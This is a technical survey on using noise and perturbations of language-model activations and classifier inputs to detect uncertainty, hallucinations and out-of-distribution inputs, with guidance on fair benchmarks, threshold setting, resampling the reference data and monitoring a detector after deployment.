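Noise can reveal uncertainty only if it is strong enough to change the output, and small changes to a language model's activations often have little effect. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) took a residual stream activation from near the start of GPT-2 small, at the last token of a ten-token text, and rotated it in random directions while keeping its length fixed. The predicted next-token probabilities barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. To turn the activation that far by adding a perpendicular vector, the vector would have to be about 84% as long as the activation. They found no such plateau when they started from a random vector instead of a real activation.

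In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) replaced the last token's activation after the first layer with $A + t(B-A)$, where $A$ and $B$ are the activations at that point for two different texts. They did this for 50 values of $t$ from 0 to 1 and measured how far the final-layer activation moved. For texts with different continuations, such as one ending in "was very" and one ending in "was in", it hardly moved at first, then jumped, then hardly moved again. Janiak and colleagues call the stretches where it hardly moved stable regions.

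They repeated this with 1,000 pairs of unrelated texts, on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and after more training, and untrained models showed almost straight lines. Hundreds or thousands of internal units changed sign along a path that crossed only one visible boundary. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

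These findings support the claim that training flattens the output around familiar data. Untrained networks lack these flat regions. Softmax saturation can't fully explain the flatness, because it also appears in the activations before softmax.

The two studies offer much less support for the claim that OOD inputs respond more strongly to noise. Neither compared familiar texts with unfamiliar ones. The random vectors in the GPT-2 experiment may be activations that no text ever produces, whereas a text in an unfamiliar language still produces a real activation, which could have its own plateau. Heimersheim cautions that the plateau result may only show that GPT-2 behaves strangely off-distribution. Activations near the edge of a stable region are sensitive because they lie between two continuations, so their sensitivity suggests ambiguity more than unfamiliarity.

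Heimersheim and Mendel also reported that moving towards another real activation changed the output sooner than moving in a random direction. Heimersheim later became less confident in this result. Lee (2024) explained that the comparison was flawed because the perturbation directions were calculated by subtracting the original activation. Lee proposed using random directions that don't depend on that activation.

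With this better baseline, *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) reports that SAE feature directions had a larger or smaller effect than random ones, depending on the type of SAE and how many features it used at once, so a concept direction does not always have more influence than a random one. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that artificial activations built from SAE features lacked the plateaus of real ones.

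### Does stability predict correctness?

The strongest positive evidence from 2026 comes from adding noise to the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (Wen, Wang et al., 2026) keeps a finished response fixed, adds Gaussian noise to all its embeddings several times, and measures how much each token's log-probability varies. A second version uses one gradient step that lowers the probability of the whole response, and scores each token by how far its log-probability falls.

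One example is a puzzle about players who swap positions. The model wrongly wrote that Claire was now "left" midfielder, and noise lowered the probability of "left" from 0.773 to 0.696. Elsewhere it began a sentence with "At", whose probability was only 0.252 because "After" or "Now" would have worked equally well. Noise barely changed this probability, lowering it to 0.248. The log-probability of "left" changed more than six times as much as that of "At". Confidence doesn't explain this difference, because the softmax formula implies that the less likely token's log-probability would change more if both logits were equally sensitive to noise.

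For each model and type of task, Wen and colleagues then took 300 responses with mistakes and checked how often the top-ranked 10% contained the first wrong step. TokUR is an older method that perturbs the weights.

| Score | Math: Llama | Math: Qwen | Math: Mistral | Logic: Llama | Logic: Qwen | Logic: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low token probability | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
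| TokUR | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Random embedding noise | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Gradient step | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

Random noise beats token probability and TokUR in every column, but its lead over TokUR is sometimes smaller than the margin of error, about 0.06. The task is also easier than detecting hallucinations, because every response is known to contain a mistake. Wen and colleagues note that a model may confidently build later steps on an earlier error, so these steps can be wrong but stable under noise.

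*Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) studies two models that reason in hidden vectors instead of written steps. Adding Gaussian noise to the input embeddings moved the hidden states further, on average, for wrong answers to GSM8K problems than for right ones. The paper reports this ordering at noise sizes of 0.01 and 0.1, but not at 1.0. A gap between averages doesn't show how well the measure would separate individual right and wrong answers.

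Other studies measure stability without adding noise. *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's internal representations of the same knowledge under different ways of eliciting it. Within each of 16 models, higher stability generally went with higher accuracy on held-out ways of asking. But stability varied widely even among correct answers, and more accurate models were not consistently more stable. A stability threshold set on one model is therefore unlikely to work on another.

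*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) found no such link. It ran language-model agents repeatedly on questions that require facts from several sources and compared their hidden states between runs. The similarity between runs did not differ significantly between 62 questions that the agents mostly got right and 21 that they consistently got wrong ($p = 0.278$). It also did not predict whether the runs agreed on an answer (correlation −0.13). With only 21 questions in one group, the study could have missed a modest difference. Linear classifiers trained on the hidden states also failed to predict which runs were correct, with AUROC between 34% and 56%.

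In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), output confidence detected hallucinations better than hidden-state probes did on all six models above 410 million parameters, by up to 15.7 AUROC points. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that surface features predicted correctness across questions about as well as hidden states did, although hidden states still helped to compare two answers to the same question. These probes don't perturb hidden states, but the results suggest that a hidden-state score should first outperform confidence and question difficulty.

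A stability score can also contain less than its name suggests. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, estimate how far the final hidden state can move before the next-token probabilities change by a set amount. The estimate is inversely proportional to the Jacobian norm:

$$\|J\|_F^2 = \sum_i p_i^2\,\|w_i - \bar w\|^2$$

Here $w_i$ is the output layer's weight vector for token $i$, and $\bar w$ is the average of these vectors weighted by the probabilities $p_i$. The weights are fixed, so the score depends only on the probabilities. The same is true for any small perturbation applied just before a linear layer.

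It also rates a model as stable when the model is very uncertain about the next token. Suppose all the relevant weight vectors lie at distance 1 from their average. The norm is then 0.71 for two equally likely tokens but only 0.03 for 1,000, so the model seems about 22 times as stable in the second case. On 309 varied prompts, Liu, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between their stability measure and the flatness of the distribution. Stability mainly followed the top token's lead only on high-confidence prompts.

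### The stable wrong answer

The model can answer "Sydney" all ten times because noise tests how far an answer scores above the alternatives, not whether it is true. Suppose the model chooses between "Sydney" and "Canberra" at one token, and "Sydney" has the higher logit. This table uses invented values for the gap between the two logits and a temperature of 0.5, and it assumes that noise shifts the gap by a Gaussian amount.

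| Lead of "Sydney" | Standard deviation of the shift | Chance of "Canberra" per answer, sampling only | Chance of "Canberra" per answer, with noise | At least one "Canberra" in ten noisy answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.8% | 1.9% | 18% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.8% | 13% | 74% |
| 12 | 1.5 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

Noise can improve on temperature sampling, which gives the same result for the top two rows, because only noise shows that one lead is much more fragile. In the bottom row, the noise would have to shift the lead by eight standard deviations to change the answer. "Sydney" could have a lead that large if the training text often associated it with Australia, and the calculation would be identical if "Canberra" had the lead instead.

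Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common such mistakes are under temperature sampling. They call an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as it. In models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, other errors became much rarer with size, but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly, so they make up a larger share of the mistakes in larger models.

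The table gives AUROC in percent for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions. Semantic entropy groups the sampled answers by meaning before computing their entropy.

| Detector | Other errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 81.9 | 63.3 |
| Semantic entropy | 88.2 | 46.1 |
| Probe on hidden states | 92.5 | 79.2 |
| Probe with a second model's hidden states | 94.1 | 86.6 |

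Tan and colleagues selected these errors because the model's sampled answers agreed. Semantic entropy measures disagreement between samples, so its result partly follows from that selection. The drops for token probability and the probe are more informative because neither method compares samples.

Tan and colleagues did not test noise on activations, which might expose some self-consistent errors. In the middle row of the invented example, where the lead is 2, 15 sampled answers would all be "Sydney" 76% of the time without noise but only about 13% of the time with it. Errors with a lead of 12 would stay consistent with or without noise. Testing noise injection only on self-consistent errors would show how many it exposes.

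A model can give a firm wrong answer even when it has the correct knowledge. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) found such hallucinations with high probability and low semantic entropy. In *HACK* (2025), between 9% and 43% of hallucinations that occurred despite correct knowledge had high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty.

The problem can even reverse how a detector ranks right and wrong answers. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) tested models that answer questions about medical images. One model, Lingshu-32B, gave answers of about three words on average and was equally confident whether they were right or wrong. A detector based on agreement between samples gave Lingshu-32B's wrong answers lower hallucination scores than its correct ones.

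A second model helps because different models tend to make different self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen's errors were self-consistent. Adding noise to one model's activations can't provide this check because every noisy copy starts from the same learned associations.

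## Testing the score and setting a threshold

Published results can't settle whether a sensitivity score will work on a new classifier. The better direction of perturbation has differed even between two OOD datasets on the same network. Developers therefore have to test the score on their own model, and the order of the steps matters:

1. State which inputs the score has to flag. A clinic may want to catch diseases that its classifier never learned, or wrong diagnoses of diseases that it did learn, and these need separate tests.
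2. Divide the ID data into four parts, for fitting any directions or subspaces, choosing the settings, setting the threshold and running the final test.
3. Choose the layer, the perturbation size, the measure and the sign without the OOD test data, and then leave them alone.
4. Collect near-OOD inputs, far-OOD inputs, and ID inputs with harmless changes, such as scans from a newer machine.
5. Compute confidence, maximum logit, energy and nearest-neighbour distance for the same inputs on the same network, and run the controls for confidence and feature norm.
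6. Repeat the test over several training runs and, within each run, over several noise seeds.
7. Set the threshold, and work out how many alarms it would raise at a realistic share of OOD inputs.

### Building a fair test set

A detector can get a high AUROC by relying on differences in how the images were prepared. ODIN's original tests included resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, but Zhang and colleagues excluded both from OpenOOD v1.5 because resizing had left obvious artifacts that made detection trivial. For near-OOD tests, they prefer images from the same source as the ID data. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for example, both come from one larger collection, so image quality does little to distinguish them.

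In *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, Lee and Kang (2026) took a similar precaution with skin images of 28 by 28 pixels. They shrank every OOD photograph to that size before enlarging all the images for the network. Without this step, a detector could have told the two groups apart by sharpness.

OpenOOD v1.5 includes "full-spectrum" tests for harmless changes, which add three variants of ImageNet to the ID side: 10,000 images with blur, noise and other corruptions, a set of drawings and other unusual styles, and a newly collected set of ordinary photographs. Zhang and colleagues found that all current methods did much worse on these tests than on the standard ones. A sensitivity score that does well on the standard tests but badly on these is probably reacting to image statistics more than to new classes.

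Repeated training runs show whether one score's lead over another is large enough to trust. Over three runs on CIFAR-10, the near-OOD AUROC of ODIN had a standard deviation of 1.85 points, compared with 0.25 for MSP. The best way to compare two scores is to subtract one AUROC from the other within each run and average the differences, because an unusually good or bad network often affects both scores.

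### How tuning on the test data inflates results

Chen and colleagues' results for the default CIFAR-100 network show how much the choice of OOD data can matter. Suppose a developer is choosing between ODIN and PRO-MSP, which push the confidence in opposite directions, to detect MNIST digits and SVHN house numbers. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| How the developer chooses | MNIST | SVHN | Average |
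|---|---|---|---|
| Best method for each set, chosen on that set | 83.8 (ODIN) | 84.4 (PRO-MSP) | 84.1 |
| Best method on the other set | 73.3 (PRO-MSP) | 74.5 (ODIN) | 73.9 |
| No choice, plain MSP | 76.1 | 78.4 | 77.3 |

Perturbation looks seven points better than plain confidence when tuned on the test data, but is three points worse when tuned on a different kind of OOD input. The second result is closer to what a user would experience, because nobody knows in advance which OOD inputs will arrive.

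Trying many settings also inflates the best result by chance alone. If 20 settings all have a true AUROC of 75%, and each measurement has an independent error of one point, the best will appear to reach about 76.9%.

Training on the test's OOD data is a more serious version of the same mistake. Ray trained the last stage of a detector on 5,000 SVHN images and tested it on the other 21,032. No image was in both sets, but the detector had still learned what house numbers look like. Ray also used Gaussian noise images in both training and testing, so two of the three OOD test sets contained familiar kinds of image. The detector's average AUROC of 94.8% is therefore not comparable with the 89.7% for nearest-neighbour distance, which used neither kind of image in training.

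OpenOOD v1.5 reduces the problem by supplying separate validation data. The CIFAR validation data consists of 1,000 ID images and 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes that do not appear in the OOD test sets. The ImageNet-1K validation data consists of 5,000 ID images and 1,763 images from OpenImage-O, a varied collection of photographs. The software tries a list of settings and uses only the one with the best validation AUROC on the test data. The benchmark also keeps the classes of any OOD training images separate from the test classes. Some of these classes overlapped in the first version, which, as Zhang and colleagues point out, turned OOD detection into ordinary supervised classification.

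Some leakage is still possible because the validation images come from the same collections as one of the test sets and share its style and file preparation, though not its classes. The validation data for CIFAR also contain no digits, so tuning on them can't show that the best direction reverses on MNIST. A stricter check is to leave out one OOD dataset at a time, choose the settings on the others, and test on the one left out.

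### Where perturbation and gradient scores stand on OpenOOD

*A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), OpenOOD's public leaderboard page, lists version 1.5 as the current release. Its main results include ODIN, a score that perturbs the input, and GradNorm, a score based on gradients. The table gives their AUROC in percent, along with the best post-hoc score in each test. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K.

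| Test | MSP | Maximum logit | ODIN | GradNorm | Best post-hoc score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 88.0 | 87.5 | 82.9 | 54.9 | 90.6 (nearest neighbour) |
| CIFAR-10, far | 90.7 | 91.1 | 88.0 | 57.6 | 93.5 (ViM) |
| CIFAR-100, near | 80.3 | 81.1 | 79.9 | 70.1 | 81.1 (maximum logit) |
| CIFAR-100, far | 77.8 | 79.7 | 79.3 | 69.1 | 82.9 (relative Mahalanobis) |
| ImageNet-200, near | 83.3 | 82.9 | 80.3 | 72.8 | 83.7 (temperature scaling) |
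| ImageNet-200, far | 90.1 | 91.1 | 91.7 | 84.3 | 93.9 (ASH) |
| ImageNet-1K, near | 76.0 | 76.5 | 74.8 | 73.0 | 78.2 (ASH) |
| ImageNet-1K, far | 85.2 | 89.6 | 89.5 | 90.3 | 95.7 (ASH) |

ODIN does worse than MSP on near-OOD inputs in all four benchmarks and better on far-OOD inputs in three. But maximum logit, which needs no perturbation, beats ODIN in seven of the eight tests. GradNorm beats MSP only on far-OOD inputs for ImageNet-1K. ASH does best on that test. It removes many of an image's late-layer activations and computes the energy from the rest, so it alters the representation but doesn't measure how far the output moves.

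PRO is newer than these results, but Chen and colleagues tested it with the same protocol. Its gains were clear on CIFAR-10 but largely absent on the default CIFAR-100 network, where adding the search to GEN raised AUROC from 81.3% to 81.4% on near-OOD inputs and from 79.7% to 79.8% on far-OOD inputs.

For the temperature-scaled version of PRO, Chen and colleagues list an example setting of one step of 0.00001 on ImageNet, compared with five steps of 0.001 on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet setting allows at most a 500th of the movement, so there is almost no perturbation. The resulting AUROC values, 76.5% and 89.6%, match those of maximum logit. When tuning drives the perturbation towards zero, the unperturbed score is the better choice.

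### Setting the threshold

The usual threshold keeps 95% of ID inputs, so we can set it without any OOD data:

1. Take ID inputs that played no part in training, fitting or tuning.
2. Compute their scores exactly as the deployed system will, with the same number of noise samples.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. With 1,000 inputs, put the threshold at the 951st.
4. Flag any new input that scores higher.

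A new ID input's score is equally likely to fall into any of the 1,001 gaps around the sorted scores, and 50 of those gaps lie above the threshold. The expected false-alarm rate is therefore 50/1,001, or 5.0%. This holds for any score, however well or poorly it detects OOD inputs, as long as new ID inputs come from the same distribution as the 1,000 inputs already scored.

The actual rate at which the threshold flags ID inputs depends on which inputs we used to set it. The standard deviation of this rate is about 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 inputs and about two points with 100, so a threshold based on 100 inputs could easily flag 3% or 7% of ID inputs.

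The number of noise samples per input has to be the same when we set the threshold and when we use it, because fewer samples make the scores more variable. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all ID inputs have the same true output variance and that the outputs are Gaussian. If we set the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate with 32 noisy runs per input and then use only eight to save compute, the rate rises to about 18%.

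### How many alarms are real

A threshold that keeps 95% of ID inputs sounds strict, but the other 5% can easily outnumber the OOD inputs. The FPR95 of 24.8% that CAPS reached on retinal scans gives an example. Out of 10,000 inputs, suppose 1% are OOD:

- Of the 100 OOD inputs, the detector accepts about 25 and flags about 75.
- Of the 9,900 ID inputs, it flags 5%, which is 495.
- It raises 570 alarms in total, and 75/570, or 13%, are real.

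The result depends heavily on how common OOD inputs are.

| Share of OOD inputs | OOD inputs flagged | ID inputs flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 of 10 | 500 | 1.5% |
| 1% | 75 of 100 | 495 | 13% |
| 10% | 752 of 1,000 | 450 | 63% |

Improving the score barely helps at this threshold. A detector that caught all 100 OOD inputs would still raise 495 false alarms if the threshold flagged 5% of ID inputs, so only 17% of its alarms would be real. If the detector caught 75 OOD inputs, it could flag at most 75 ID inputs, or 0.76%, for at least half its alarms to be real. FPR95 doesn't measure how many OOD inputs it would catch at that stricter threshold, so the test should also report the share of OOD inputs caught when the threshold keeps 99% and 99.9% of ID inputs.

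Whether 13% is good enough depends on what happens after each alarm. A doctor who checked 570 scans at random would find only about six OOD scans, so the detector makes the search about 13 times as efficient. If each alarm instead stops a machine, the 495 needless stops may do more harm than the 75 catches prevent.

Harmless changes in the scans cause more false alarms. If a tenth of the ID scans come from a newer machine and the detector flags 40% of those, the overall false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 8.5%, and the number of false alarms rises from 495 to about 840.

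### Resampling the reference data

Many detectors compare an input with a reference set, the ID examples that supply class centres or neighbours. A different choice of examples would give slightly different scores and could reverse some verdicts. Lee and Kang measured this effect in September 2026, using a simple detector on representations from a fixed vision transformer:

1. Score each input by its distance to the nearest class mean, with a penalty for inputs unusually close to the mean of all the data.
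2. Draw a new reference set of the same size from each class's examples, with replacement, so that some examples appear several times and others not at all.
3. Recompute the means and the scores, and repeat this 200 times.
4. Take the standard deviation of each input's 200 scores, which Lee and Kang call its verdict instability.

Apart from the penalty, a short formula predicts the instability $T$:

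$$T(x) \approx \frac{\sigma(u)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of reference examples in the nearest class, $u$ is the direction from that class's mean to the input, and $\sigma(u)$ is the class's spread in that direction. The full formula, which includes the penalty, has no fitted parameters and explained between 82% and 97% of the variation in measured instability on four datasets.

The number of examples matters most when classes differ in size. In DermaMNIST, a set of skin images, the seven classes have between 80 and 4,693 reference examples. Replacing each class's count with the average cut the explained variation from 92% to 28%.

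Instability affects a verdict only if the score is close to the threshold. If the scores are roughly Gaussian under resampling, the chance that a verdict flips is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{|s(x)-t|}{T(x)}\right)$$

where $s(x)$ is the score and $t$ the threshold. With a spread of 2 and 400 examples, $T$ is 0.1, and a score 0.2 from the threshold has a 2% chance of flipping. With only 25 examples, $T$ is 0.4 and the chance is 31%.

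### Which scores track the instability

Lee and Kang then computed 11 common OOD scores and correlated each with the instability of the simple detector. They did not resample the reference data for those scores, so the study doesn't show how often a verdict from MSP or Mahalanobis distance would change.

On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, nine of the 11 scores had a negative correlation, so a higher OOD score tended to go with a more reproducible verdict. Four of the nine were distance scores and five were based on logits, including MSP, energy and ODIN. Lee and Kang explain that far-OOD inputs mostly lie in directions in which the nearest class varies little, so $\sigma(u)$ is small. The two scores with a positive correlation both measure how the reference data spread locally.

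They also tested each score as a way for a system to decide which inputs to set aside. The table compares the average instability of the remaining inputs with what it would be if inputs were set aside at random, averaged over removing anywhere from none to half of the inputs. A positive value means the score did worse than random.

| Score | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K | DermaMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
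| Spread of neighbour distances | −7.0% | −8.8% | −19.7% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | −5.6% | −6.8% | −19.7% |
| Energy | +2.0% | +3.0% | −14.3% |
| MSP | +2.3% | +1.9% | −6.8% |
| Mahalanobis | +3.9% | +3.2% | +13.1% |

Each result had the same direction in all ten repetitions, but most of the harmful effects are small. A positive value in the table means more instability but not necessarily more flipped verdicts, because an input far above the threshold can have a large $T$ and almost no chance of its verdict flipping.

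The same scores rank differently when the aim is to avoid wrong classifications. On CIFAR-100, MSP was the best of the five at this, and the spread of neighbour distances did worse than random.

Of the 11 scores, only ODIN perturbs the input. On ImageNet-1K, its correlation with instability went from −0.22 with no perturbation to −0.09 at the standard perturbation size and about zero at three times that size. None of the 11 perturbs a hidden layer, so the effect on latent sensitivity scores is an open question.

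### What this means for fitted directions and subspaces

A score that adds plain random noise to a hidden layer uses no reference set other than the inputs that determine its threshold. CAPS, P-OCS and ViM also use a reference set of ID examples to estimate a direction or subspace. The following estimates extend Lee and Kang's reasoning to such scores and are not results from their paper.

Concept directions are least reliable for rare classes, because the estimated centre of a class typically misses the true centre by $\sqrt{V/n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $V$ is the variance of the representations summed over all dimensions. Suppose $V = 100$ and the class centre lies 5 units from the point where the concept direction starts. With 25 examples, the error is 2 units, which turns the direction by about 22°, while with 400 examples the error is 0.5 units and the angle is about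 6°.

CAPS builds its concept vector by summing the directions of the 20 most active features, so the vector can jump when a new sample of images moves one feature out of the top 20 and another in. If the feature directions have equal length and are at right angles, one swap turns the concept vector by about 18° and four turn it by about 37°. Weighting features by their average activation would make these jumps smaller, because features near the cutoff would count for less.

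A subspace of main directions can change under resampling if the last direction included and the first one excluded have similar variances, because the two can swap places. Mahalanobis distance has a related weakness. It gives the most weight to the directions with the smallest variance, which are hard to estimate when a class has fewer examples than the representation has dimensions.

To test how much the verdicts depend on the choice of reference data, we can resample the images within each class, refit the directions or subspace, reset the threshold, and score the same test inputs again. After 100 or 200 rounds, we can calculate the share of rounds in which each input's verdict flips, and we should report these shares separately for each class. If the method uses a sparse autoencoder, we can keep it fixed during resampling to save compute, but we still need a few autoencoders trained with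 different random seeds, because their features vary too.

### Signs that the score has stopped working

The share of flagged inputs is the easiest quantity to monitor. In the example with 1% OOD inputs, it should stay near 5.7%, with chance variation of only about 0.2 percentage points on 10,000 inputs. A rise to 8% could mean more OOD inputs or a harmless change such as a new camera, and someone has to look at the flagged inputs to tell which. A fall to 2% is also a warning, as a software update may have changed the image scaling or reduced the noise.

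Missed OOD inputs are much harder to find. In the same example, the detector accepts about 9,430 inputs, of which 25 are OOD, so a reviewer would have to check nearly 400 accepted inputs to find one. Regularly inserting known OOD inputs takes less work. A detector that catches 75% of them will catch about 150 out of 200, and is unlikely to catch fewer than 138 by chance. The inserted inputs should include near-OOD ones, because a detector can stop catching these while still catching obvious cases.

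Repeatedly scoring a fixed set of ID inputs helps to show whether the detector or the incoming data has changed. If the scores of the fixed set move after an update, the detector has changed, but if only the scores of new inputs rise, the change is in the data.

After the classifier is retrained, the score needs to be tested again as well as given a new threshold. Chen and colleagues compared an ordinary ImageNet network with one trained using PixMix, which mixes patterned pictures into the training images. GradNorm's far-OOD AUROC was 90.3% on the ordinary network and 72.3% on the PixMix network, while MSP's was 85.2% and 85.6%. Resetting the threshold on ID data would have kept the false-alarm rate at 5% on both networks, so that rate would not have revealed GradNorm's drop in detection.

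### When to use a simpler score

A simpler score is the better choice in any of these cases:

- A formula gives the sensitivity score directly from the logits or the feature norm.
- The score adds nothing on new data to a model that already includes confidence and feature norm.
- Its lead over the best simple score is smaller than the variation between training runs.
- The best sign differs between the OOD datasets in the test. A distance score is safer here.
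- The goal is to catch wrong predictions on familiar inputs, and the sensitivity score does not beat both confidence and entropy.
- A class has too few examples for a stable direction, as shown by frequent flips under resampling. Maximum logit needs no fitted direction.
- The extra passes make the system too slow, or force it to use so few noise samples that the ranking changes from one seed to the next.
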